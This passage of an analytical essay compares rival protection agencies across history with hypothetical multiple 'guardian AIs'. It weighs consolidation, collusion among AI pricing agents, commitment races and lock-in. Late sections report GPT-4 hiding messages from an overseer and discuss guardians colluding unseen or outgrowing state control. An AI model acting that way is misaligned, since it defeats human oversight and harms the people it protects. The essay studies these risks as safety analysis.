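Territorial division was more common. It describes the claim clubs, the mafia families, Iceland's lordships after 1190, much of Somalia, and Medellín in Colombia. More than 350 small gangs operate in Medellín, and nearly every low- or middle-income neighbourhood has one. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 118 gang leaders and members and used a survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the research, also titled *Gang Rule*. The state was the main protector overall, but in about a third of city blocks residents said the gang provided the most security. Blattman and colleagues suggest that gangs keep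 order partly to avoid raids and arrests, so more policing could give them more reason to govern.

Medellín has hundreds of enforcers and a fairly strong state, but a resident who dislikes the local gang usually has to move to get a different one. Only early Iceland, urban Russia and, briefly, Colorado had rival enforcers whose clients lived side by side.

### Arbitration and collusion

Friedman's prediction that separate enforcers would settle disputes without constant war largely held up. Icelandic chieftains did so for about 260 years. Border law lasted longer, although two governments ran it. Russian gangs and security firms also mostly negotiated. Nozick argued that such arrangements between evenly matched agencies would become a government. Somaliland's did, but the other cases show that this was not inevitable.

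The record supports Cowen and Sutter's claim that established enforcers can collude to keep out newcomers. Mafia bosses decided who could sell protection, Russian gangs destroyed crews that used their names without permission, and Wyoming's ranchers shut small owners out of the roundup. There is much less direct evidence that rival enforcers agreed on what to charge for protection, though secret agreements leave few records. The record contains no example of a cartel that taxes everyone, which is Cowen and Sutter's most speculative step. Where people came to pay something like a tax, they usually paid it to a single local power, such as an Icelandic lord or al-Shabaab.

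### Equal strength and easy entry

Rough equality in strength between enforcers prevented a quick victory but did not reliably bring peace. The two sides in Shelby County, Texas, fought for five years without a winner, and Somaliland's clans fought wars both before and after agreeing on a government. Equality also tended not to last. In Iceland, a chieftain who gained a rival's followers had more men for the next quarrel, so a small lead could grow.

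Easy entry kept the number of enforcers high, but it helped clients only when newcomers competed for customers, as Russian security firms did. In eastern Congo, newcomers were usually armed groups looking for villages to control. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, in *On the Ends of the State*, found that when the Congolese state negotiated with rebels, new rebel groups appeared. Offering talks rewards people for having an armed group, so more people form one.

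Iceland had the opposite problem because the law limited the number of chieftaincies. Entry therefore affects the number of enforcers, but an open market for protection also needs something to stop newcomers from seizing their customers.

### Wealth and local monopolies in eastern Congo

Case studies cannot easily separate the effect of wealth from everything else that differed between places. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tried to do this for eastern Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas. His *On the Origins of the State* (2020) examines when an armed group stops raiding a place and settles there as Olson's stationary bandit. The figures below come from his 2018 manuscript.

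His team reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mines from 1995 to 2013. Ten surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people to compile the village's history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. Some of the events were almost twenty years old by then, so errors of memory are likely.

The study used two sudden price rises that had little to do with Congolese armed groups. In 2000, demand for coltan, an ore used in electronics, jumped after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing. Gold became much more expensive after 2006, when investors bought it as a safe asset. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, which porters must carry out in sacks, while a day's gold weighs a few grams and a miner can swallow it.

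The statistical model compares places with and without each mineral as prices change:

outcome = place effect + year effect + γ₁(has coltan × log coltan price) + γ₂(has gold × log gold price) + error.

The place effect removes lasting differences between villages, and the year effect removes events that affected the whole region. For a single armed group controlling a coltan mine, γ₁ was 0.07, so doubling the price raised the chance of such control by 0.07 × ln 2, or about 5 percentage points. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of doubling each price. Estimates in brackets are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

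| Outcome | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the village or its mines | 14 | (−4) |
| One armed group controls the mine | 5 | (3) |
| An armed group taxes ore leaving the mine | 4 | (−3) |
| One armed group controls the village | (3) | 8 |
| An armed group provides security in the village | (1) | 10 |

Higher coltan prices led to more attacks and then to local monopolies at the mines, where the winners could tax the sacks of ore. Gold was too easy to hide, so armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, and taxed people and markets instead. The strongest groups took the most profitable places. Sánchez de la Sierra repeated the mine and village estimates over every possible run of years, and the main effects stayed positive in about 70 per cent of them, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is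 uncertain.

One of these groups, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017. It controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, about 16 per member. It took a census, sold mining permits, punished theft and charged businesses a 10 per cent tax on turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the government's. Rival rulers can therefore compete a little on price even where clients cannot safely switch.

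Whether villagers gained depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra counted 615 episodes in which one group controlled a village, and in 229 of them the group came from outside the area. Where he asked about legitimacy, households considered village militias legitimate in 75 per cent of episodes and outside groups in 17 per cent. He used a 2003 peace agreement, under which many groups withdrew, to compare villages they had held with villages that no group had controlled. Militia rule raised a welfare index by 0.71 standard deviations, while rule by outside groups had no clear effect.

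The index combined the number of people moving in, the number of weddings, and savings held as livestock. Most of the gain came from people moving in, and the estimated effect on savings was almost zero. Newcomers may have been escaping worse places, so the result is better evidence that militias offered relative safety than that they made villagers richer.

Coltan also weakened one reason to govern well. When its price rose, groups ruling the villages near coltan mines became less likely to run courts and tax offices there, while a higher gold price had the opposite effect. A ruler who can tax sacks of coltan at a roadblock needs less from the villagers, so has less reason to settle their disputes. Iceland's church tithe may have worked similarly, since its recipients were paid regardless of how they treated their followers.

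The study measures when a local monopoly forms. It does not show whether rivals could have shared a village peacefully, or track whether the region came under a single ruler. Eastern Congo still had 132 armed groups in 2017. A villager could face one enforcer while the province had dozens, so whether a system looks consolidated depends partly on the size of the area examined.

Henn and colleagues found that security of tenure also matters. When a military operation made it impossible for rebels to tax certain villages, the same rebels plundered them. This supports Olson's argument that a bandit treats people better when he expects to keep collecting from them. It also means that weakening a local monopoly can make its former subjects less safe.

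### Ties between rival groups

Enforcers with friends or relatives on the other side found it easier to make peace. Such ties helped Icelandic mediators arrange truces, and the Moscow gunfight of 1994 ended when former colleagues happened to recognize each other. English officials presumably restricted marriages across the Scottish border because they feared that family ties would protect raiders.

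The same ties could speed up consolidation, as the marriages and alliances of Iceland's leading families did. Ties across groups are therefore a good explanation for why disputes ended without much bloodshed, but not for why enforcers stayed separate.

### Is government inevitable?

Almost every stateless system in the table eventually came under a government. The economist Randall Holcombe argued in 2004 that this was bound to happen. In his view, people could get protection and other public goods without a state, but the strong will always find it worthwhile to rule the weak. He therefore advised people who value liberty to set up a limited government before someone imposes a worse one.

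Leeson and Stringham (2005), in *Is Government Inevitable?*, replied that this requires two assumptions. The strong must be so much stronger that fighting costs them little, and the weak must have no way to make trade more profitable than robbery. They gave an example from nineteenth-century West Central Africa, where travelling middlemen were much stronger than the producers they bought from:

1. The producers harvested nothing in advance, so a raiding party found nothing to steal.
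2. The middlemen could go home with nothing or pay now for goods to collect later.
3. Those who paid in advance needed the producers alive and healthy, and had a reason to protect them from other raiders.

This shows that weaker people can sometimes change a bandit's incentives. But Congo's gold miners also made their output hard to steal, and armed groups responded by ruling their villages.

Leeson and Stringham also listed long-lasting stateless societies, some of them large. The Tiv of West Africa had more than a million people, and estimates for the Nuer of East Africa reach 400,000. Many such societies ended only with colonial rule in the nineteenth century. They added that the rarity of anarchy today proves little, because someone in 1500 could have used the same reasoning to call democracy impossible. They also argued that Holcombe's reasoning undermines his own solution, because if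 the strong always get their way, nothing keeps a limited government limited or protects it from a stronger neighbour.

Holcombe replied, in a piece printed with their article, that these societies were poor and that predators have little reason to govern people who own almost nothing. Somalia, the only current example, had an income of about $200 a head. He also pointed out that an established government rarely has to fight its own citizens, because the threat of force is enough; the US tax agency's budget was less than half a per cent of federal revenue. He accepted that centuries of change might make anarchy possible, but said his analysis covered only the next few decades.

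The Congo study supports Holcombe's point about poverty, since armed groups settled where there was more to tax. Geloso and Salter (2020), in *State capacity and economic development*, argue that no society has been rich without a strong state because a rich society without one would attract attacks from neighbours that had one. If they are right, a stateless society faces danger from outside as it grows richer, even if its protective agencies never fight each other.

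Their argument is about whether stateless societies survive among states, while Nozick and Friedman disagreed about what rival agencies would do to one another. A colonial power's takeover of the Tiv supports Holcombe, but it doesn't show whether Tiv groups would have merged on their own. The Tiv and the Nuer also organised themselves largely by kinship, so they are a poor test of agencies whose clients can leave.

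Leeson and Stringham's other example of lasting anarchy is the world itself, because no government stands above all states. They argue that even small countries can make conquest expensive. But Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, compared eight older state systems and found no general tendency for rival states to balance each other. In ancient China, one of the systems in the companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, the state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BCE, after more than two centuries of war and without an outside power finishing the process. Qin was already a government with a territory and an army, however, so its victory resembles competition among Konrad and Skaperdas's lords more than competition among Friedman's firms.

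### What a dozen cases can show

Block (2005), in *Governmental Inevitability*, agreed with Holcombe that government is unnecessary but denied that it is inevitable. Holcombe (2007), in *Is Government Really Inevitable?*, replied that Block had overlooked the larger issue of how anyone could tell whether it is inevitable. The available cases make it hard to tell.

Only Iceland, southern Somalia and Somaliland had several armed enforcers and no working state. All three moved towards consolidation, but that would happen one time in eight even if each had only a 50% chance of doing so. Somaliland's clans chose a president after about two years, the courts won Mogadishu after fifteen, and it took roughly 250 years for a single lord to replace the competing chieftains in any Icelandic district.

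People on one side of the argument also chose many of the cases. Friedman made Iceland famous, Anderson and Hill went to the American West to test his predictions, and Leeson looked for places where self-governance had worked. Such searches tend to find systems that lasted longer or worked better than usual. Official history has the opposite bias, because successful states keep records and celebrate their origins. Sánchez de la Sierra quotes Tilly's observation that most of Europe's political units of 1500 later disappeared, and that "only the positive cases are well-documented". Historians may therefore underestimate how often attempts to consolidate power failed.

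Several records are also too short to show whether competition would have lasted. Someone who studied Iceland only from 930 to 1030 would have reported a century of stable competition. The frontier associations operated on their own for only a few years.

Conquest by a neighbour is harder to classify. It is a failure if the question is whether a society of protective agencies can survive in a world of states, but it only ends the observation if the question is whether agencies merge when left alone. The years before the conquest are still evidence on the second question, provided that the society was not conquered because its agencies were already merging.

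That condition often fails here. Rival Icelandic chieftains sought the Norwegian king's backing against one another, and Somali warlords took American money to fight the courts. Competition gave outsiders a way in, so their intervention was not simply bad luck. But outsiders also protected some rivals who would otherwise have lost, as African Union troops did in Mogadishu, so it would also be a mistake to count every intervention against private enforcement.

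## What the cases suggest for several guardian AIs

AI systems might one day do some of the enforcement that chieftains, wardens and gangs did in these cases. A guardian AI would have the power and mandate to enforce a few basic rules, such as bans on murder and on building weapons of mass destruction, while leaving people free in everything else. Nobody has built one. If people ever try, they will have to choose between one guardian and several, and the historical cases offer some evidence about whether several would stay independent.

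Several guardian AIs could be arranged in different ways. Each might control a territory, as a mafia family does. They might compete for clients who live side by side, as Iceland's chieftains once did. Or they might all enforce the same rules on everyone and watch one another, so that if one abused its power, the rest would step in. Only guardians that competed for clients would let people change protectors without moving.

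### What writers on AI have proposed

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Bostrom allowed that it could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Because the definition depends on who has the final say, several guardians bound by an agreement that none could break might together count as a singleton. Nozick reasoned similarly when he treated evenly matched agencies with a common court as one federal judiciary.

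Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 essay on lock-in that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outsider was strong enough to stop it. The goals could stay the same because computers can store an exact description of them and check copies for errors. If they are right, a guardian that absorbed its rivals could hold power far longer than any Icelandic lord did.

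*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents in general, meaning systems that act with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people need them to compete. Cowen's cartel of protective agencies would be an example of collusion.

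General intelligence might also first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues raise this possibility in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025). A single guardian might then consist of many agents, and safeguards built for one system could miss what the group was doing.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, one of those colleagues, describes a world in which everyone has a personal AI agent. A delivery lorry's agent might pay residents who dislike diesel fumes, or choose another route if they asked too much. Users could leave a provider whose agents served them badly. In a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) similarly imagines agents that negotiate and verify agreements cheaply. Krier keeps the state as court and enforcer and rejects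 the idea that AI would let people do without it. His proposal therefore resembles today's commercial arbitration, with many competing providers backed by one state. A commenter on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, objected that people with stronger agents could cheat the payment system and bribe the enforcers.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) applies Nozick to advanced AI. It draws on the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which a minimal state protects many different communities that people are free to join or leave. A guardian AI might do the minimal state's job. That would settle how communities could coexist under one guardian, but if there are several, Nozick's earlier argument about rival agencies applies.

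The comparisons with chieftains, gangs and fairs that follow are inferences from the historical cases, not claims that any of these writers makes.

### An enforcer without followers

Icelandic farmers had some power over a chieftain because he needed them to stand beside him at the assembly. Friedman relied on a similar restraint when he said that the opinion of the men with guns prevents a coup. A guardian that acted through drones or control of computer networks would need chips, electricity and money, and it could lose many clients without losing any force.

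The Icelandic tithe and Congolese coltan suggest that enforcers treat people worse when they depend less on them. A guardian with its own power stations and data centres would also depend less on people. Its soldiers could not refuse an order or recognise a former colleague on the other side, as armed men did in Moscow in 1994.

However, the same independence removes one cause of consolidation. If a guardian's strength did not depend on how many clients it had, taking over a beaten rival's clients, as in Nozick's spiral, would not help it win the next fight. Durrenberger's chieftains also had to keep expanding to reward their supporters, which a machine would not need to do.

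On balance, the loss of followers seems to make a plural arrangement less likely to last. Clients would lose their main leverage over a guardian, which could still grow by acquiring computers or defeating its rivals.

### Copies of one model

Cowen's advice to count the sources of final judgement instead of the firms applies to AI too. Krier expects many agents to be built on a few models, and two guardians built on the same model might make the same decisions in the same circumstances even if different companies ran them. Russia's big security firms were similarly linked by their staff's ties to the state services.

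Hammond and colleagues describe a form of reasoning that could let such guardians coordinate without communicating. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma might think that a very similar opponent will probably make the same choice it does, and so decide to cooperate. This would help two guardians avoid a war, but it would also help them cooperate in exploiting their clients.

An example shows how much independence matters. Suppose five guardians watch for the same dangerous act, and each has a 1 per cent chance of missing it.

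- If any one guardian can stop the act and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.
- If the five are copies that make the same mistakes, the chance is still 1 per cent, as if there were only one.
- If each guards a different place and a lapse in any of them is a disaster, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent.

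Guardians with separate origins may find it harder to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment used older models that could not agree on a side beforehand, so it shows only that different conventions can cause accidents. Iceland's chieftains avoided much of this trouble by sharing one body of law.

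### Does computing power favour one winner?

Friedman expected many agencies because large agencies have little advantage over small ones in guarding a street. But with AI, developers spend heavily on training a model once and can then run millions of copies, so a guardian with many clients could spread the training cost among them. A stronger guardian might also use its extra computing power to plan better, find weaknesses in its rivals' software or improve its own.

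Peace between guardians would depend partly on how reliably an advantage in computing power leads to victory. Suppose two guardians dispute a claim worth 100, and one has 60 per cent of the computing power and the other has 40. Fighting costs the stronger one 20, and arbitration costs it 5.

- If the chance of winning is proportional to computing power, the stronger guardian wins 60 per cent of the time and expects 60 − 20 = 40 from a fight.
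- If the chance is proportional to the cube of computing power, it wins 77 per cent of the time and expects 57.
- An arbitrator who finds for each side half the time offers it 50 − 5 = 45.

The stronger guardian accepts a fair hearing under proportional returns but refuses one under cubic returns. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth, or whether either describes how guardians would fight.

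By contrast, Krier expects developers to compress and specialise models, because running a very general model for every task is expensive. That would leave a varied population of systems. This seems right for everyday protection, such as checking a contract or watching a door. But Hanson's point about military scale concerns the rare, violent part of protection, where a hundred cheap specialised systems might lose to one excellent general one.

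Guardian AIs' dependence on computing power could slow consolidation. Data centres are large and need chips and electricity that other people supply, so rivals could notice a guardian building up its strength more easily than an Icelandic farmer could tell who really controlled a chieftaincy.

### Commitments that others can check

Russian protectors had to find out whether a man belonged to the gang he named. Guardian AIs might be able to check much more. Hammond and colleagues write that agents made of code could in principle read one another's programs, or run a copy of another agent to see how it would behave, but that such methods have found few practical uses so far. Reading the program of a modern AI model also reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand.

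If the methods did work, arbitration would be more reliable, because each guardian could commit to obeying a court's verdict in a way the others could verify. A guardian could also reveal how strong it was without exposing its weak points, and rivals who agree about who would win have less reason to fight.

The ability to make credible commitments would also help a cartel. Caplan and Stringham argued that agencies could cooperate on arbitration more easily than on prices, because an agency gains by cheating on a cartel. If members could bind themselves to an agreement, they could not cheat, and the two kinds of cooperation would become equally easy. Hammond and colleagues call this ability "dual-use" because it also makes threats more believable.

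Quick detection of cheating, on its own, would also help a cartel. In the invented cartel discussed earlier, members stay loyal if δ, the weight they give to money one period later, is at least 0.8. A period is the time the others take to notice cheating. An agency that values next year's money at half of this year's would cheat if detection took a year, because its δ would be 0.5. If detection took a week, its δ would be 0.5^(1/52), or about 0.987, and it would stay loyal.

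Guardians could also commit to admitting newcomers, publishing their verdicts and never merging. Whether they would depends partly on who can check that they keep these commitments. If guardians can inspect one another but clients can't inspect them, clients will have to trust the guardians' own reports, and verification will help guardians collude more than it helps clients.

### Speed and striking first

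Icelandic law gave an accused man at least two weeks' notice before an assembly, and friends of both sides used such delays to arrange truces. Guardian AIs might decide to attack and do so within seconds. If the side that moves first usually wins, each has a reason to attack merely because the other might.

Suppose two guardians each control half of something worth 100. Each side loses 30 by fighting for all of it, whether or not it wins, and the side that strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time.

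- Peace is worth 50.
- Striking first is worth 60 − 30 = 30.
- Being struck first is worth 40 − 30 = 10.

A guardian will then strike only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to strike first. If the first strike wins 70 per cent of the time, striking is worth 40 and being struck is worth 0, so a guardian will strike if it thinks that likelihood is more than 20 per cent. Neither guardian wants war in either case.

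Automatic retaliation might deter a first strike, but it adds the danger of mistakes. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to override it. Several guardians might also enter what Hammond and colleagues call a commitment race, in which each hurries to commit to a threat before the others do and the threats turn out to be incompatible.

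Speed could also prevent wars. Guardians could negotiate as fast as they could fight, and one that predicted it would lose might give way at once. Cowen and Sutter foresaw this kind of peace among human agencies. It saves lives but can be unjust.

### Pricing experiments

Researchers have not tested rival guardians with real power, but they have tested whether AI agents that sell goods compete or collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the design of one such experiment, by Sara Fish and colleagues. Two agents based on the language model GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the previous 100 rounds of prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. The researchers measured prices mainly over the last 50 rounds. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

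Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether this happens when the agents differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but did not know how customers would respond to a price. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit, and gave some agents less information about competitors' past prices. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

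| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and an adapting Q-learning program | 8% |
| One patient agent and a fixed Q-learning program | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
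| Five patient agents | 3% |

Q-learning is an older method by which a program learns the value of each action through trial and error. The language models never settled into lasting collusion with the Q-learning programs, apparently because they could not interpret each other's signals. This supports the idea that guardians of different origins would collude less. But a difference in size alone did not help, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

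The results for four and five agents also favour Friedman, who expected conspiracy to fail among large numbers of competitors. He had about ten thousand in mind, far more than five. But these agents could punish a cheat only through prices. They could not refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer or wreck his premises, and the historical enforcers used methods like these to keep their markets closed.

### Is anyone enforcing the agreement?

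High prices may not mean that a cartel exists. A cartel holds because its members punish cheats, and Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test for punishment. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare its rival's behaviour in the two markets. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut also charges 1.63 in the next round.

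Of the nine language models tested in pricing without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them almost exactly, though only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Some kept prices high for reasons unrelated to their rivals, such as following a fixed rule that didn't adjust for the currency unit.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed mark-up regardless of its rival's price. Against an opponent that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices near the monopoly level but never to punish undercutting. Against one that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each trained model with its own copy, the last two types could earn the same cartel profits, but only the one trained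 against the opponent that undercut it would punish a copy for undercutting. This happened in only four of nine training runs, and the punishment made only large cuts unprofitable.

These findings weaken the claim that AI agents form cartels, since many of the agents seem to reach cartel prices by accident. The findings are less reassuring about guardians, because a peace between guardians could look solid for years even if none would act against a guardian that broke it. Designers could test for this in advance by copying the system, making one guardian in the copy break the agreement, and seeing whether the others respond.

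Real markets also give some evidence. German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins rose by 9 per cent at stations with local competitors and by 28 per cent in places with two rivals. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software, and suggest that collusion may need similar agents on every side.

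But AI agents do not always cooperate when it would help them. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which 15 language models shared a fishery, a pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. The best models avoided exhausting the resource only 54 per cent of the time. In another 2024 study, five models played the leaders of eight countries, and all of them escalated conflicts to some degree. Current models are much more capable, so these results may be out of date. Neither experiment gave the agents an agreed court.

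AI agents can also evade supervision. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages from an equally capable overseer in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. The rates rose significantly when the communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Guardians meant to check each other might therefore cooperate without people noticing.

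### What designers could take from the cases

For guardians to have separate origins, they would need different developers, training data, hardware and maintenance staff as well as different owners, because a shared supplier could end up with final control over all of them. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that differences in method and information do more to prevent collusion than differences in size. Guardians would still need some shared conventions, as the driving experiment showed.

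People would also need a way to leave a guardian safely, which many Icelandic farmers had because they owned their land. A guardian that also ran its clients' bank accounts, homes or power supply would be more like the Russian gang that owned half its client's company. Krier expects competition and low switching costs to make agents loyal, but switching disciplines a guardian only if the guardian loses something when a client leaves. Each client could control a share of the guardian's budget or computing power and take it along to the next guardian. Guardians would then depend on their clients somewhat as chieftains depended on their followers, but this would also bring back Nozick's spiral, since popular guardians would grow stronger. A cap on each guardian's share of computing power could limit this.

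Such a ceiling should be paired with limits on combination. Iceland capped the number of chieftaincies, but one man could still control several. A useful limit would therefore be based on who controls the computers and gives the orders, and would leave newcomers free to start. With three equal guardians, any two that combine outweigh the third, while with five it takes three. The pricing experiments would be a poor basis for choosing five, because agents with force can punish cheats in ways that the agents in those experiments could not.

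Somebody has to enforce the limits. If the guardians do it themselves, they need the power to act together against one that grows too large, and Cowen feared they would use that power against newcomers. Hanson gave the job to a central authority that would handle only defence and antitrust. That authority would have to be stronger than any guardian, which would make it the singleton that having several guardians was meant to avoid. Human governments might do the job instead, provided they kept direct control of something every guardian needed, such as electricity.

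The guardians would need an agreed court before their first serious dispute, before it is clear which side each guardian will be on. Iceland drew lots for judges and the Anglo-Scottish border used mixed juries, and both practices made it harder for a strong party to pick its judges. The New York Convention treats new and old arbitration bodies equally. Designers could also copy this rule, so that access to the court would not depend on the existing guardians' goodwill.

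Researchers can try out such institutions on AI agents first. *CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark that compares four families of mechanisms that might sustain cooperation. It uses six language models and four social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does. The benchmark assumes that agents care only about their own gain, which is sensible for testing a court that must work even when a guardian has bad motives.

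### Where the comparison fails

Guardian AIs would begin in a world of armed states, where companies have to obey the law. In that respect they would be more like today's security firms than Icelandic chieftains, and their early good behaviour would be weak evidence of what they would do without a government. Police can restrain a security guard because they are stronger than he is, but a guardian able to stop states from building dangerous weapons might be stronger than the states. States could therefore gradually lose the ability to restrain guardians without anyone deciding that they should.

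Human enforcers also had ambitions that a guardian might lack. Chieftains wanted rank and an inheritance for their sons, and gang leaders wanted money. If developers trained a guardian to have no wish to expand, much of the evidence about consolidation would not apply to it. But developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend or confirm that they have done so. A guardian's human owners could also want it to expand, even if it had no such wish itself.

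Death interrupted the power of human enforcers, which might not happen with guardian AIs. Iceland's great families lost and gained chieftaincies as men died, quarrelled with their heirs or retired to monasteries, and Russian gangs lost leaders to prison and shootings. A guardian could run from backups indefinitely. The 250 years Iceland took to produce its first local lordships are therefore a poor guide to how long rival guardians would take to consolidate. Machines could act much faster, but they might also hold a stable balance for much longer than a family could.

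A single failure would also do far more damage than in the historical cases. Friedman estimates that Iceland's civil wars killed only a few hundred people, and a weak chieftain mostly endangered his own followers. Krier points out that bargaining cannot deal with someone who means to release a deadly pathogen, and he leaves that to the state. Competition between guardians could make the danger worse, because a person with such plans would choose whichever guardian policed laboratories most loosely, and the other guardians' clients would bear the risk. Guardians might compete over how quickly they answered calls or how well they settled disputes, but they would all have to enforce the same standard on the few rules where one lapse could kill millions.
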